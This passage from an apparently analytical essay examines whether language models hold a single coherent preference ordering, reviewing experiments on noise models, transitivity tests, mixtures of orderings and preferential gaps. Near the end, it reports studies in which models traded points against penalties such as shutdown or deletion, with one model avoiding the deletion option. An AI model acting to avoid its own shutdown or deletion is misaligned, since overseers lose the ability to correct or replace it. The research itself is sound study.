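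The agent used comparisons because they improved its choices. When information was noisy, it chose more valuable gambles on average than agents that could only calculate values separately or only make comparisons. On ordinary menus, it typically calculated all three expected values and then chose. On decoy menus, it usually also compared prizes before choosing, presumably because the calculations had left two gambles too close to separate. Raising the penalty for gathering information made the agent check less and weakened the menu effects.

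This is good evidence that a menu effect doesn't require changing or conflicting objectives. The agent's reward was the same throughout training, and its choices depended on the menu because the menu helped it estimate which gamble would earn that reward. Natenzon and Howes had shown that such an agent was possible in theory, and Chen and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce one, though they built in the ability to compare gambles and the agent learned when to use it.

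The result has limits as a model of language models. Chen and colleagues adjusted the noise and cost settings until all three effects resembled the human ones, so the experiment shows that the effects can arise together, but not that they usually will. The agent never chose between only two gambles, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether adding an option raises another's share. The two leading gambles in the attraction test were also equally good, as Ann and Ben are, so the agent had nothing to lose when the decoy influenced its choice. A language model's evaluations would have to contain much larger errors to explain a reversal between options it clearly values differently.

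In the traffic simulation in Sun and Li (2025), *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, commuters chose between a toll road and a free road. Adding a second, inferior toll road shifted traffic towards the original toll road, which is a decoy effect. But a language model reviewed each day's journeys and picked which roads should get more use, and a fixed rule then adjusted the commuters' choices. The effect could have come from the language model, so the simulation doesn't show that learning from a single fixed reward produced it.

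## Testing whether one ordering plus noise explains the choices

If a policy has one ordering and expresses it noisily, a single scale of values should predict its choice between two options it hasn't compared before. Mazeika and colleagues tested this prediction in *Utility Engineering*, and their results are the best evidence that language models have such an ordering. Chawla and colleagues tested and rejected the narrower claim that the noise is also equal for every option.

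### Fitting a scale to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each model had to choose between pairs of these outcomes. The researchers collected ten answers for each pair in each order and averaged across the two orders.

They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

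P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The variance describes how much an outcome's value seems to fluctuate from one answer to the next. If two outcomes have average values of 1 and 0 and both have a variance of 1, the model chooses the better one 76% of the time. If the worse outcome's variance is 9 instead, that falls to 62%.

A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked the model to choose between the outcomes in 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs with similar fitted values and few earlier comparisons. They then used the fitted scale to predict the model's choices on other, randomly chosen pairs.

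The tests covered 18 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families and five commercial models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. All 23 were released before 2025. The table compares GPT-4o with a simulated model that answers at random.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers that went to the more popular option | 90.3% | 58.7% |
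| New pairs where the scale predicted the more popular option | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Sets of three outcomes with a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

The random model's 58.7% is above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly evenly.

The fit was better for more capable models. Across models, the scale's accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. In the original version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues also report that cycles became rarer as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.79 between the scores and the logarithm of the cycle rate.

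The scale also extended to gambles. When a model compared a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, with other outcomes, the gamble's fitted value was close to the average value of its possible results. This too held more closely for more capable models. Gambles are a harder test than another pair of the same kind, because a ranking alone doesn't determine how far apart the outcomes are.

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the scales of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions, adding typing errors, changing the option labels or putting the question after a long software log. They report high correlations between the scales. Easy comparisons account for part of that agreement, as they do in Trhlik and colleagues' repeat of the experiment.

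### What a high accuracy score leaves open

These results show that GPT-4o doesn't choose at random. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that it uses several orderings, because the accuracy score counts only which option in each pair wins more often. Suppose a model follows one ordering in 70% of its answers and the exact reverse in the other 30%. In every pair, the option ranked higher by the first ordering then wins 70% of the time, so a single scale could predict every winner and score 100%.

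In the example, the more popular option gets 70% of the answers in each pair, but for GPT-4o it got 90.3% on average. If GPT-4o also follows a second ordering, that ordering must therefore produce few of the answers or agree with the main ordering on most pairs.

A good fit in one setting also doesn't show that the same scale applies in others. Mazeika and colleagues asked a language model to answer as various American politicians and fitted a scale to each. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares preferences over 6,000 tasks for a default assistant and six other characters, including an evil one and a slacker. No two of their scales had a correlation above 0.51.

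These are examples of a mixture of orderings in which the prompt determines which one applies. But they are weak evidence against a context-free ordering in the default assistant, because the prompts told the model to play someone else.

### The same method on newer models

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted the same kind of scale to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four sets of outcomes: lives saved by religion, lives saved by nationality, animals saved by species, and political policies. The scales predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and the lowest of the 28 scores, one for each model and outcome set, was 88.9%.

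The policy results are the most informative because, in the other three sets, a model can get many comparisons right by picking the larger number of lives. That shortcut isn't available for policies, but the scales still predicted 92.1% of choices between them.

Critics of *Utility Engineering* objected that answers to multiple-choice questions are only stated preferences, and that a model might not act on them. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. The outcome came from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking.

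Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better entries, because telling them that the competition was important and that they had to perform well produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the outcomes motivate a model. Their result shows that the ordering didn't carry over from choosing between outcomes to working for them. It doesn't show that the ordering is absent, since the scales predicted the choices well. One possible reason is that even the low-ranked outcomes were often good, such as saving lives, so the model had a reason to write well for those too. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, the judges preferred the resulting entry to one from a prompt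 that named no cause only 40.5% of the time.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. The tasks were Quora-style questions in one experiment and office tasks from the GDPval set in another.

On the questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Wang and colleagues calculated this from the raw choices, without correcting for position. When they left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for the office tasks, which is compatible with no trend.

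They prefer the figures for all the models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. That comparison is reasonable for predicting behaviour but wrong for deciding whether an ordering exists, since a model with one ordering and a large bonus for the option listed first can also choose in a cycle. The fall in cycles may therefore be partly due to weaker position bias in newer models rather than more coherent preferences.

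### The strong stochastic transitivity deficit

Chawla and colleagues looked at how often each option wins, not just which one wins more often. They tested seven open-weight models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters on four tasks. In the two factual tasks, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment on how the public thinks self-driving cars should behave.

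Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels.

Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against all the others. For three items i, j and k in that order, the SST deficit is

max( max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ) − pᵢₖ, 0 )

where pᵢⱼ is the share of answers that choose i over j. Suppose a model chooses i over j 70% of the time, j over k 80% of the time, and i over k 60% of the time. SST requires it to choose i over k at least 80% of the time, so the deficit is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it chose i over k 90% of the time, the deficit would be zero. A model's score on a task is its average deficit over all sets of three.

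Even a model that satisfied SST would have a score above zero, because random sampling sometimes lowers the third rate and the formula counts only shortfalls. To estimate how large a deficit to expect from chance, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the difference in their Borda counts. The curve could have any shape, as long as a larger difference never lowered the win rate. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and calculated the deficit in each.

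The real deficits were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. The simulation relies on an approximation that works best when the items are close in value, so the size of the excess is less certain for models that choose the same item almost every time in most pairs.

### Whether position or wording could explain the result

A model might fail the test because the researchers pooled answers to different wordings or orders. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess remained. The median excess across the eight combinations ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. The latter figure means that the average shortfall was about nine percentage points larger than equal noise would produce.

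Keeping the order fixed rules out an effect of mixing the two orders, but it doesn't remove position bias. Chawla and colleagues numbered the items and, in each combination, always listed either the lower-numbered or the higher-numbered item first. A bias toward the item listed first therefore helped some items more than others.

A constant bonus for being listed first can break strong stochastic transitivity (SST) even when the model has one ordering and equal noise. Suppose A leads B by 1 in log-odds, B leads C by 1, and being listed first adds 0.8. If C is listed before both A and B, and A before B, the model chooses A over B 86% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 77%. The last figure is 9 percentage points below the 86% that SST requires.

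The pooled answers also failed the test in nearly every case, and a constant bonus for position can't explain this because those answers are counterbalanced. But they combine four wordings, which might produce different preference orderings. Someone defending a single ordering could therefore attribute the pooled failures to wording and the other failures to position. Needing two explanations makes that defence less plausible, and averaging the two presentation orders within each wording would test it directly.

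### Fitting several orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture of orderings instead. Their model gives the probability of choosing i over j as

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) S(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

Here πₖ is the share of answers given under ordering k, θᵢₖ is the value of item i in that ordering, and S turns log-odds into a probability. Of the answers given under ordering k, αₖ is the share that come from a coin toss, which allows for a model whose output includes a statement that it is picking at random.

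Suppose a model uses one ordering for 70% of its answers and chooses A over B in 90% of them, then uses another ordering for the remaining 30% and chooses A in only 20% of those. Overall, it chooses A in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of answers.

With only one ordering and no coin tosses, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank items from pairwise comparisons. Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five orderings and summarised the result as an effective number:

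exp( −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ )

Two orderings with equal shares give an effective number of 2. If one accounts for 90% of answers and the other 10%, the effective number is about 1.4.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
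| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An asterisk marks an estimate from a fit that did not converge reliably.

On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering that protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The public's answers fit about 2.6 orderings. The largest accounts for 59% of the answers and resembles Gemma 4's. Another 26% come from an ordering that protects doctors and executives instead. Because the public's answers came from many people, these orderings may belong to different people rather than to one person who switches between them.

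DeepSeek-R1 14B's effective number of 4.89 is close to the maximum of five. Chawla and colleagues' method worked well on simulated choices with up to four orderings, but less well with five. So the figure is good evidence that a few orderings didn't fit DeepSeek's choices, but not that DeepSeek has five distinct sets of values.

Some of the fitted orderings are also hard to interpret as values. One of Gemma 3 12B's orderings protects a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a pushchair.

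### Predicting choices the model hasn't seen

A mixture has more adjustable values than a single ordering, so it will usually fit the same data better. To check for this, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden choices, repeating this until they had hidden every pair once.

In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering, and the largest gains were on half-lives and the car dilemmas. This supports the mixture more strongly than the SST test, which can only provide evidence against equal noise. The gains were small or absent on jokes and city populations, although the method had found more than one ordering for most models on both tasks.

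The comparison also omits a model with one ordering and a different amount of noise for each item. Both of the single-ordering models that Chawla and colleagues tested assume that every item is equally noisy. Giving each of the 50 items its own variance would add about 50 adjustable values, roughly as many as each extra ordering adds. If this model predicted the hidden choices just as well, there would be little reason to add more orderings.

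The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found an effective number of 1.00, or a single ordering. A single Bradley–Terry ordering satisfies SST, even if some choices are coin tosses. Yet with wording and order fixed, all eight had an excess deficit, from 0.011 for Gemma 4 on city populations to 0.077 for OLMo on half-lives. The method may have missed a minor ordering, or the violations may come from position bias or unequal noise.

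### Unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues present their result as a challenge to *Utility Engineering*, which they describe as assuming independent and identically distributed noise. But that paper, by Mazeika and colleagues, fits a separate mean and variance for each of its 500 outcomes, so its noise, though independent, isn't identically distributed.

The difference matters because a single ordering with unequal noise can fail SST, as the traveller choosing between Paris and Rome did. Suppose three options have average values of 2, 1 and 0. The first two have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the third has one of 10. The formula from *Utility Engineering* gives these choices:

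| Comparison | Difference in average value | Combined standard deviation | Better option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First against second | 1 | 0.14 | almost 100% |
| Second against third | 1 | 10 | 54% |
| First against third | 2 | 10 | 58% |

Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires the policy to choose the first option over the third almost every time, and the policy's actual rate falls short of that by about 0.42. Yet the policy has one ordering, and it chooses the better option more than half the time in every pair.

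The basic Thurstone model gives every option the same variance. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) treats it as a special case of a wider model that allows unequal variances. Chawla and colleagues' test is evidence against the basic model but doesn't by itself refute the wider one.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the special case. It applies the *Utility Engineering* method to a different set of 500 items but fixes every standard deviation at 1, so a failure of SST counts directly against that version.

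### A test that unequal noise could fail

Choices can still rule out the model in *Utility Engineering* if they violate moderate transitivity, a weaker condition that the model must satisfy because it has the same form as He and Natenzon's. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives the exact version, in which the policy must choose A over C more often than the smaller of its rates for A over B and B over C, unless all three rates are equal. The example with the noisy third option satisfies this condition, because the policy chooses the first option over the third 58% of the time and the smaller rate is 54%.

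Now compare two sets of choice rates that both violate SST:

- With rates of 70%, 80% and 75%, the deficit is 0.05. The third rate is above 70%, so one ordering with unequal noise could produce these choices.
- With rates of 70%, 80% and 60%, the deficit is 0.2. The third rate is below 70%, so one ordering with unequal noise could not produce them.

The average deficit combines both kinds of violation. It could be large because many sets of three are like the second example, which would count against *Utility Engineering*, or because a few items are very noisy. The "MST" column in Chawla and colleagues' results reports a multiplicative cycle residual, which doesn't measure moderate transitivity.

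Chawla and colleagues' best example is more than a violation of SST. GPT-OSS 20B's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman form a cycle, which a single ordering with unequal noise could produce only through sampling error. But they chose this example from the 19,600 possible sets of three. A stronger case against one ordering would require more such cycles than sampling error and position bias would produce.

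Allowing unequal noise also has a drawback. If a model has no settled preference about an outcome, the fit can assign that outcome a very large variance and still place it on the scale. An outcome separated from many others by preferential gaps could look the same, because the model might choose it about half the time against each of them. Distinguishing noise from a gap requires comparing the outcome with a series of steadily better alternatives.

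### Correlated noise

Correlated errors can also break SST. Suppose the three options again have average values of 2, 1 and 0, but all have a standard deviation of 10. The first two are near-copies, such as two versions of the same joke, so whatever makes one seem funnier on one occasion does the same for the other. If their errors have a correlation of 0.999, the policy chooses the first over the second about 99% of the time, but chooses the first over the unrelated third option only 56% of the time.

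This policy has a single ordering and the same variance for every option, but it still fails SST. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether choices reflect correlated noise or several orderings unless it models the correlations explicitly.

Noise in the car dilemmas is plausibly correlated, because the items share features such as age, sex, profession and whether the person is crossing legally. If the weight a model gives to youth varies from answer to answer, the values it assigns to all the children will rise and fall together. One could describe this as noise in a single ordering or as a switch between orderings that give more or less weight to youth. If the variation is large, the two descriptions make different predictions, because a mixture of distinct orderings can produce majority cycles, while normally distributed errors around fixed average values can't,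 even if the errors are correlated.

### Several orderings of the same facts

The factual tasks help check what a fitted ordering means. A city has only one population, so inconsistent answers about populations involve factual errors and don't show that a model has plural values. Yet four of the seven models had an effective number of orderings of at least two on city populations, and four had about two or more on half-lives. Qwen 2.5 14B had a higher effective number for half-lives (4.48) than for the car dilemmas (2.81).

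Much of the confusion concerned particular items. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two of its fitted orderings and 41st in the most common one. The two orderings that ranked it third together accounted for 41% of the answers. SST failed in 13.8% of the sets of three that included Denver, compared with 5.7% overall. Qwen 2.5 14B had a similar problem with Louisville.

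Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral and joke tasks. Unequal noise describes the Denver case more simply, with the model having one ordering of cities but being very unsure where Denver belongs in it. Its answers about Denver seem to jump between two positions rather than vary smoothly, so a normal distribution would describe them only roughly.

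The same mathematical pattern can therefore arise whether a model is unsure about an item or applies different values to it. A model might be as unsure how to judge an executive crossing illegally as it is about the size of Denver. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for independent signs of the orderings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. If DeepSeek's reasoning cited protecting the vulnerable when its answer followed one ordering and obeying the law when its answer followed another, the evidence that it applies different values would be much stronger.

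## Telling indifference from a gap in the preferences

Suppose a model chooses between outcomes A and B 100 times, in counterbalanced order, and picks each 50 times. It may be indifferent or have a preferential gap, and only a gap rules out a complete ordering. Both would produce the same even split, and another 10,000 answers would only measure that split more precisely. The difference matters in practice because Thornley's proposal for safer agents requires gaps and would not work with indifference.

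Forced choices can't distinguish indifference from a gap in the preferences. Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that a choice of x over y shows that the chooser finds x at least as good as y only if we assume that her preferences are complete. A scale of value fitted to forced choices therefore assumes completeness, and it will put A and B at about the same point whether the policy is indifferent between them or its preferences don't rank them.

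### The small-improvement test

Philosophers distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences by slightly improving one option. Suppose a woman has job offers as a teacher and a carpenter and prefers neither. The school then adds $50 a year to its offer. If she still has no preference, then neither job was better and, as Boot explains, they weren't equally good either.

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes a version that improves each option in turn. Someone has no preference between A and B, prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and yet has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. Hare calls this attitude insensitive to mild sweetening. Testing both improvements guards against mistaking an exact tie for a gap. If carpentry had been worth $50 more to the woman all along, the school's raise would produce an exact tie. But a $50 raise for the carpenter instead would put carpentry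 $100 ahead, and she would prefer it.

The test assumes transitivity, since it infers that A+ must beat B given that A+ beats A and A equals B. Raleigh points out that someone could instead assume completeness and conclude that transitivity fails, so the pattern itself doesn't show which of the two to give up. This matters less for a trained policy than for a theory of rationality, because a context-free ordering needs both.

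A different objection, from Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008), is that "better than" and "equally good" may be vague, in which case there is no fact about whether teaching is better than carpentry. Neither the test nor a policy's choices can distinguish this vagueness from strict incomparability.

### Separating the two by choices alone

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer can often tell indifference from a gap in the chooser's preferences without asking her. Someone who is indifferent between two options ranks them the same way against every other option, so if she prefers one of them to a third, she also prefers the other to it. If she prefers neither of the two but ranks them differently against some third option, she is undecided between them.

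This requires a weaker consistency condition than the usual one. Suppose the woman would accept either job when offered plain teaching or carpentry. If she were also offered teaching with the extra $50, she would accept that or carpentry, but not plain teaching. The standard condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules this out. She accepted plain teaching when carpentry was available, and she still accepts carpentry, so she should still accept plain teaching. Eliaz and Ok's condition requires her to accept plain teaching only if, for each job she now accepts, she has accepted plain teaching when that job was also on offer. She never accepts plain teaching when the same job is available with more pay, so her choices satisfy the condition.

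Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, extend the method to choice probabilities. One of their examples has the same pattern as the ice-cream choices: two pairs are split evenly, and in the third one option is always chosen. Under their method, this pattern counts as indecision rather than indifference.

Their method counts y as preferred to z only if the person never picks z. They warn that if she sometimes picks every option from every menu, her choices automatically pass the test for indifference. This seriously limits the method for language models, because softmax gives every answer some probability at any temperature above zero. A researcher therefore has to look at how the probability changes as one option improves, rather than look for an option the model never picks.

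### What several improvements would show

The invented percentages below show how often each of four policies chooses A over a fixed B as A improves from step 1 to step 7.

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent at step 4, no noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One ordering with noise | 18 | 27 | 38 | 50 | 62 | 73 | 82 |
| Gap, settled by coin toss | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
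| Incoherent | 20 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

If a policy is indifferent between A and B, its rate of choosing A jumps as soon as A improves. Noise turns that jump into a gradual rise, so the first two rows differ only in how noisy the policy is. A gap in the preferences instead keeps the rate flat until A improves enough for the policy to prefer it to B, which may not happen within the range tested. In the last row, improving A from step 3 to step 4 makes the policy less likely to choose it.

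A flat stretch is evidence of a gap only if the policy reliably picks each improved option over the one before it, which the researcher has to check by having it compare them directly. Even then, a flat line is hard to tell from a shallow rise. The traveller who found Paris hard to compare with Rome might choose Rome only a few percentage points less often once Paris came with a voucher. Distinguishing 50% from 55% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 answers at each step.

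A policy that has a gap in its preferences and chooses by position would also produce a flat line at 50%. But if it chooses by an irrelevant detail of the wording, it might pick A at step 3, B at step 4 and A again at step 5, which looks just like incoherence.

### A hundred value ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test of this kind on language models. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, varying a single property. One of the resulting seven-step ladders has "A human is happy for ten minutes" as its middle step. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt.

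Each model first compared the steps of a ladder with one another. It then compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements, such as one about saving an alligator, and answered ten times in each order at temperature 0. The 100 ladders gave 3,000 seven-point curves per model. Ajayi and colleagues count a curve as coherent if the model's rate of choosing the ladder outcome never falls from one step to the next.

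Excluding GLM-4.5 Base, the models picked the better step in an average of 97.3% of comparisons within a ladder. Only 59.5% of the curves against fixed statements never fell, averaged over all 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant overall rise.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Significant rise, no reasoning | Significant rise, reasoning |
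|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
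| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are. They also dispute that coherence grows with scale, since GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4 in both settings.

### What a falling curve can mean

The slides for *Incoherent Values?* describe a fall as a cycle, in which the model prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to the alligator, and the alligator to step 4. The preferences form a cycle only if the fall crosses 50%. A fall from 100% to 95% also fails the test, although the model still usually makes the same choice.

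The measure also gives very different scores to policies with the same preferences. These pass rates are calculated for hypothetical policies that give 20 answers at each of seven steps.

| Hypothetical policy | Curves that never fall |
|---|---|
| Always takes the option listed first | 100% |
| Always takes the fixed statement | 100% |
| One ordering, with the true rate rising from 20% to 80% in equal steps | under 30% |
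| Gap across three steps, a coin toss for each answer | 24% |
| Gap across all seven steps, one arbitrary answer per prompt, repeated ten times | 3% |
| Gap across all seven steps, a coin toss for each answer | 0.2% |

A policy with a gap in its preferences across the whole ladder passes the test every time if it chooses by position, and almost never if it chooses at random. A noisy policy with a good ordering usually fails. A falling curve may therefore reflect either noise or a gap, and a curve that never falls may come from a policy that ignores the ladder.

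Setting the temperature to 0 removes much of the noise, because a model then gives nearly the same answer each time it sees a prompt. Ajayi and colleagues report that the rates were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and they take this to show that the models were committed to their choices. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at temperature 0 even a policy with no preference outputs whichever letter has a marginally higher score every time. Rates near 0% or 100% do require the same choice in both orders, so position didn't decide most of the comparisons, but some detail of the wording could have.

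The wording varied within each ladder. The middle step is the original outcome, often a short sentence. Opus 4.6 wrote the other six steps, which in the happiness ladder are longer and more descriptive. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared that ladder with saving an alligator, its rate fell at two points, including from step 3 to the original sentence at step 4. GPT-5.5 checked the 146 ladders before the experiment, and 100 were kept, but it clearly approved all six improvements in only nine of the 146. Ajayi and colleagues kept ladders that were inconclusive on this check if they passed the other two, and they acknowledge that models may see some neighbouring steps as equivalent.

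### What the trend measures add

The significance figures come from the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether answers favour higher steps more than chance would. The test treats the 20 answers at each step as independent. If the ten repeats of a prompt always match, only two of those answers are independent, and a policy that answered each prompt arbitrarily would show a "significant" rise in roughly 30% of its curves instead of 5%. The average of 77.2% is far above 30%, so the models were responding to the improvements.

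A second measure, isotonic R², shows how closely the best-fitting curve without reversals matches the data. It averaged 0.932 out of 1, although a steadily falling curve can also score highly. Ajayi and colleagues then used 80% of the comparisons in each ladder to predict the rest. In 91.8% of pairs with one answer that favoured the ladder outcome and one that didn't, the prediction was higher for the answer that favoured it, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the step numbers. This test keeps repeated answers together, so matching repeats don't inflate the score.

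A curve can pass one measure and fail the other. Without reasoning, at least 61% of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves rose significantly overall but also fell somewhere. At least 22% of Opus 4.6's curves with reasoning never fell but had no significant rise, so the model chose much the same way however good the ladder outcome became. Reasoning lowered the share of curves with a significant rise in all six models tested with and without it, even though it raised the share that never fell in five of them. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from flatter curves.

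The falls can't be explained by assuming that choices against the fixed statements were as noisy as direct comparisons between steps. GPT-5.4 without reasoning picked the better step in 99.0% of direct comparisons. Even if all its mistakes were between neighbouring steps, it would still have got about 96% of those comparisons right. With the same noise in its choices against the fixed statements and roughly evenly spaced steps, no more than about one curve in 20 would fall, but 59% did.

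A single preference ordering with unequal noise could still explain the results, because two degrees of happiness are easier to compare with each other than with an alligator's life. A gap in the preferences would have the same effect. Ajayi and colleagues argue against noise because it would spread the failures evenly, whereas in the runs without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. But this unevenness is evidence only against equal noise, since both gaps and unequal noise should produce more falls where outcomes are hard to compare. The differences between topics are also based on few ladders: four about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

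Rewording every step several times would help separate these explanations. If a fall appears in every rewording, the model probably has a real cycle. If the falls change position between rewordings and the average stays near 50% over several steps, a gap is more likely. If the average rises slowly instead, the model probably has one ordering but the comparison is difficult. Ajayi and colleagues define checks for whether each fall is larger than sampling error, but their results tables don't include them.

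### Trade-offs that don't appear

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, made an option steadily worse instead of better. They told eight models to aim for the highest score in a game where picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. Picking 3 also brought a penalty of strength 0 to 10, such as reduced computing capacity, shutdown or deletion. In another version, picking 2 earned the model free time. The design extends *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), in which GPT-4o and Command R+ gave up points once the promised pleasure passed a threshold.

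Each model answered 50 times at each of the 11 strengths. Mikaelson and colleagues detected no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence (54.2%), and they suggest that current systems lack unified preferences.

But a model can have a preference without showing a trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1's choices didn't change with the strength of four of the six consequences, and the Claude models were generally reluctant to give up the three points. A model that ranked the points above every penalty on offer would produce the same pattern, as would one that simply obeyed the instruction to maximise points. If a model had a gap in its preferences and chose at random, its choices wouldn't vary with strength either, but they would split about evenly. When the penalty was deletion, Opus 4.1 stopped choosing option 3 as soon as the strength rose above zero, so it could respond to a penalty.

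The classification can also understate trade-offs when a model's choices are noisy. A trade-off counted as more than "weak" only if the model's rate of picking 3 moved in one direction through all ten increases in strength. With 50 answers at each strength, a model whose true rate fell steadily from 100% to 0% would break this rule by chance more than half the time. GPT-4o's rate changed by 90 percentage points as capability restrictions grew, but its trade-off counted as weak because the rate didn't always move in the same direction.

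The choices also had no consequences. Wang and colleagues class the results as stated preferences because no model actually lost computing capacity or faced deletion.

### Letting the chooser decline

A more direct approach is to offer an answer such as "no preference". As the experiments on the value of lives showed, models sometimes use this option heavily, perhaps because neutrality seems the acceptable reply. They can also fail to use it when it is correct. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models received a partial list of preferences and had to say which of two bundles those preferences favoured. When the list didn't settle which, the right answer was "can't decide". Two models almost never gave that answer, although they correctly answered every matched question that the list did settle. Rewriting the lists in ordinary language made no difference.

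That experiment shows that a model may turn an incomplete ranking stated in the prompt into a definite answer, even when it could decline. A model that rarely answers "no preference" may therefore still have gaps in its own preferences, though the experiment doesn't show whether the tested models do.

Economists have tried to give people a reason to answer accurately. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus. At the end, one menu determined the reward. Someone who had picked every card on it received one at random, so picking a worse card along with a better one was risky. Anyone who switched to a card they had earlier left out lost some of their cash. The choices of 100 people came close to a consistent ranking, and 83% of those rankings contained at least one tie.

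Gerasimou's method assumes complete preferences, so it can distinguish indifference from strict preference but not from a gap in the preferences. Someone who can't compare two gift cards might tick both, just as an indifferent person would. Letting people defer the choice is more informative. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) examines people who sometimes deferred but were consistent whenever they chose. For most of them, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted better than one with a complete ranking.

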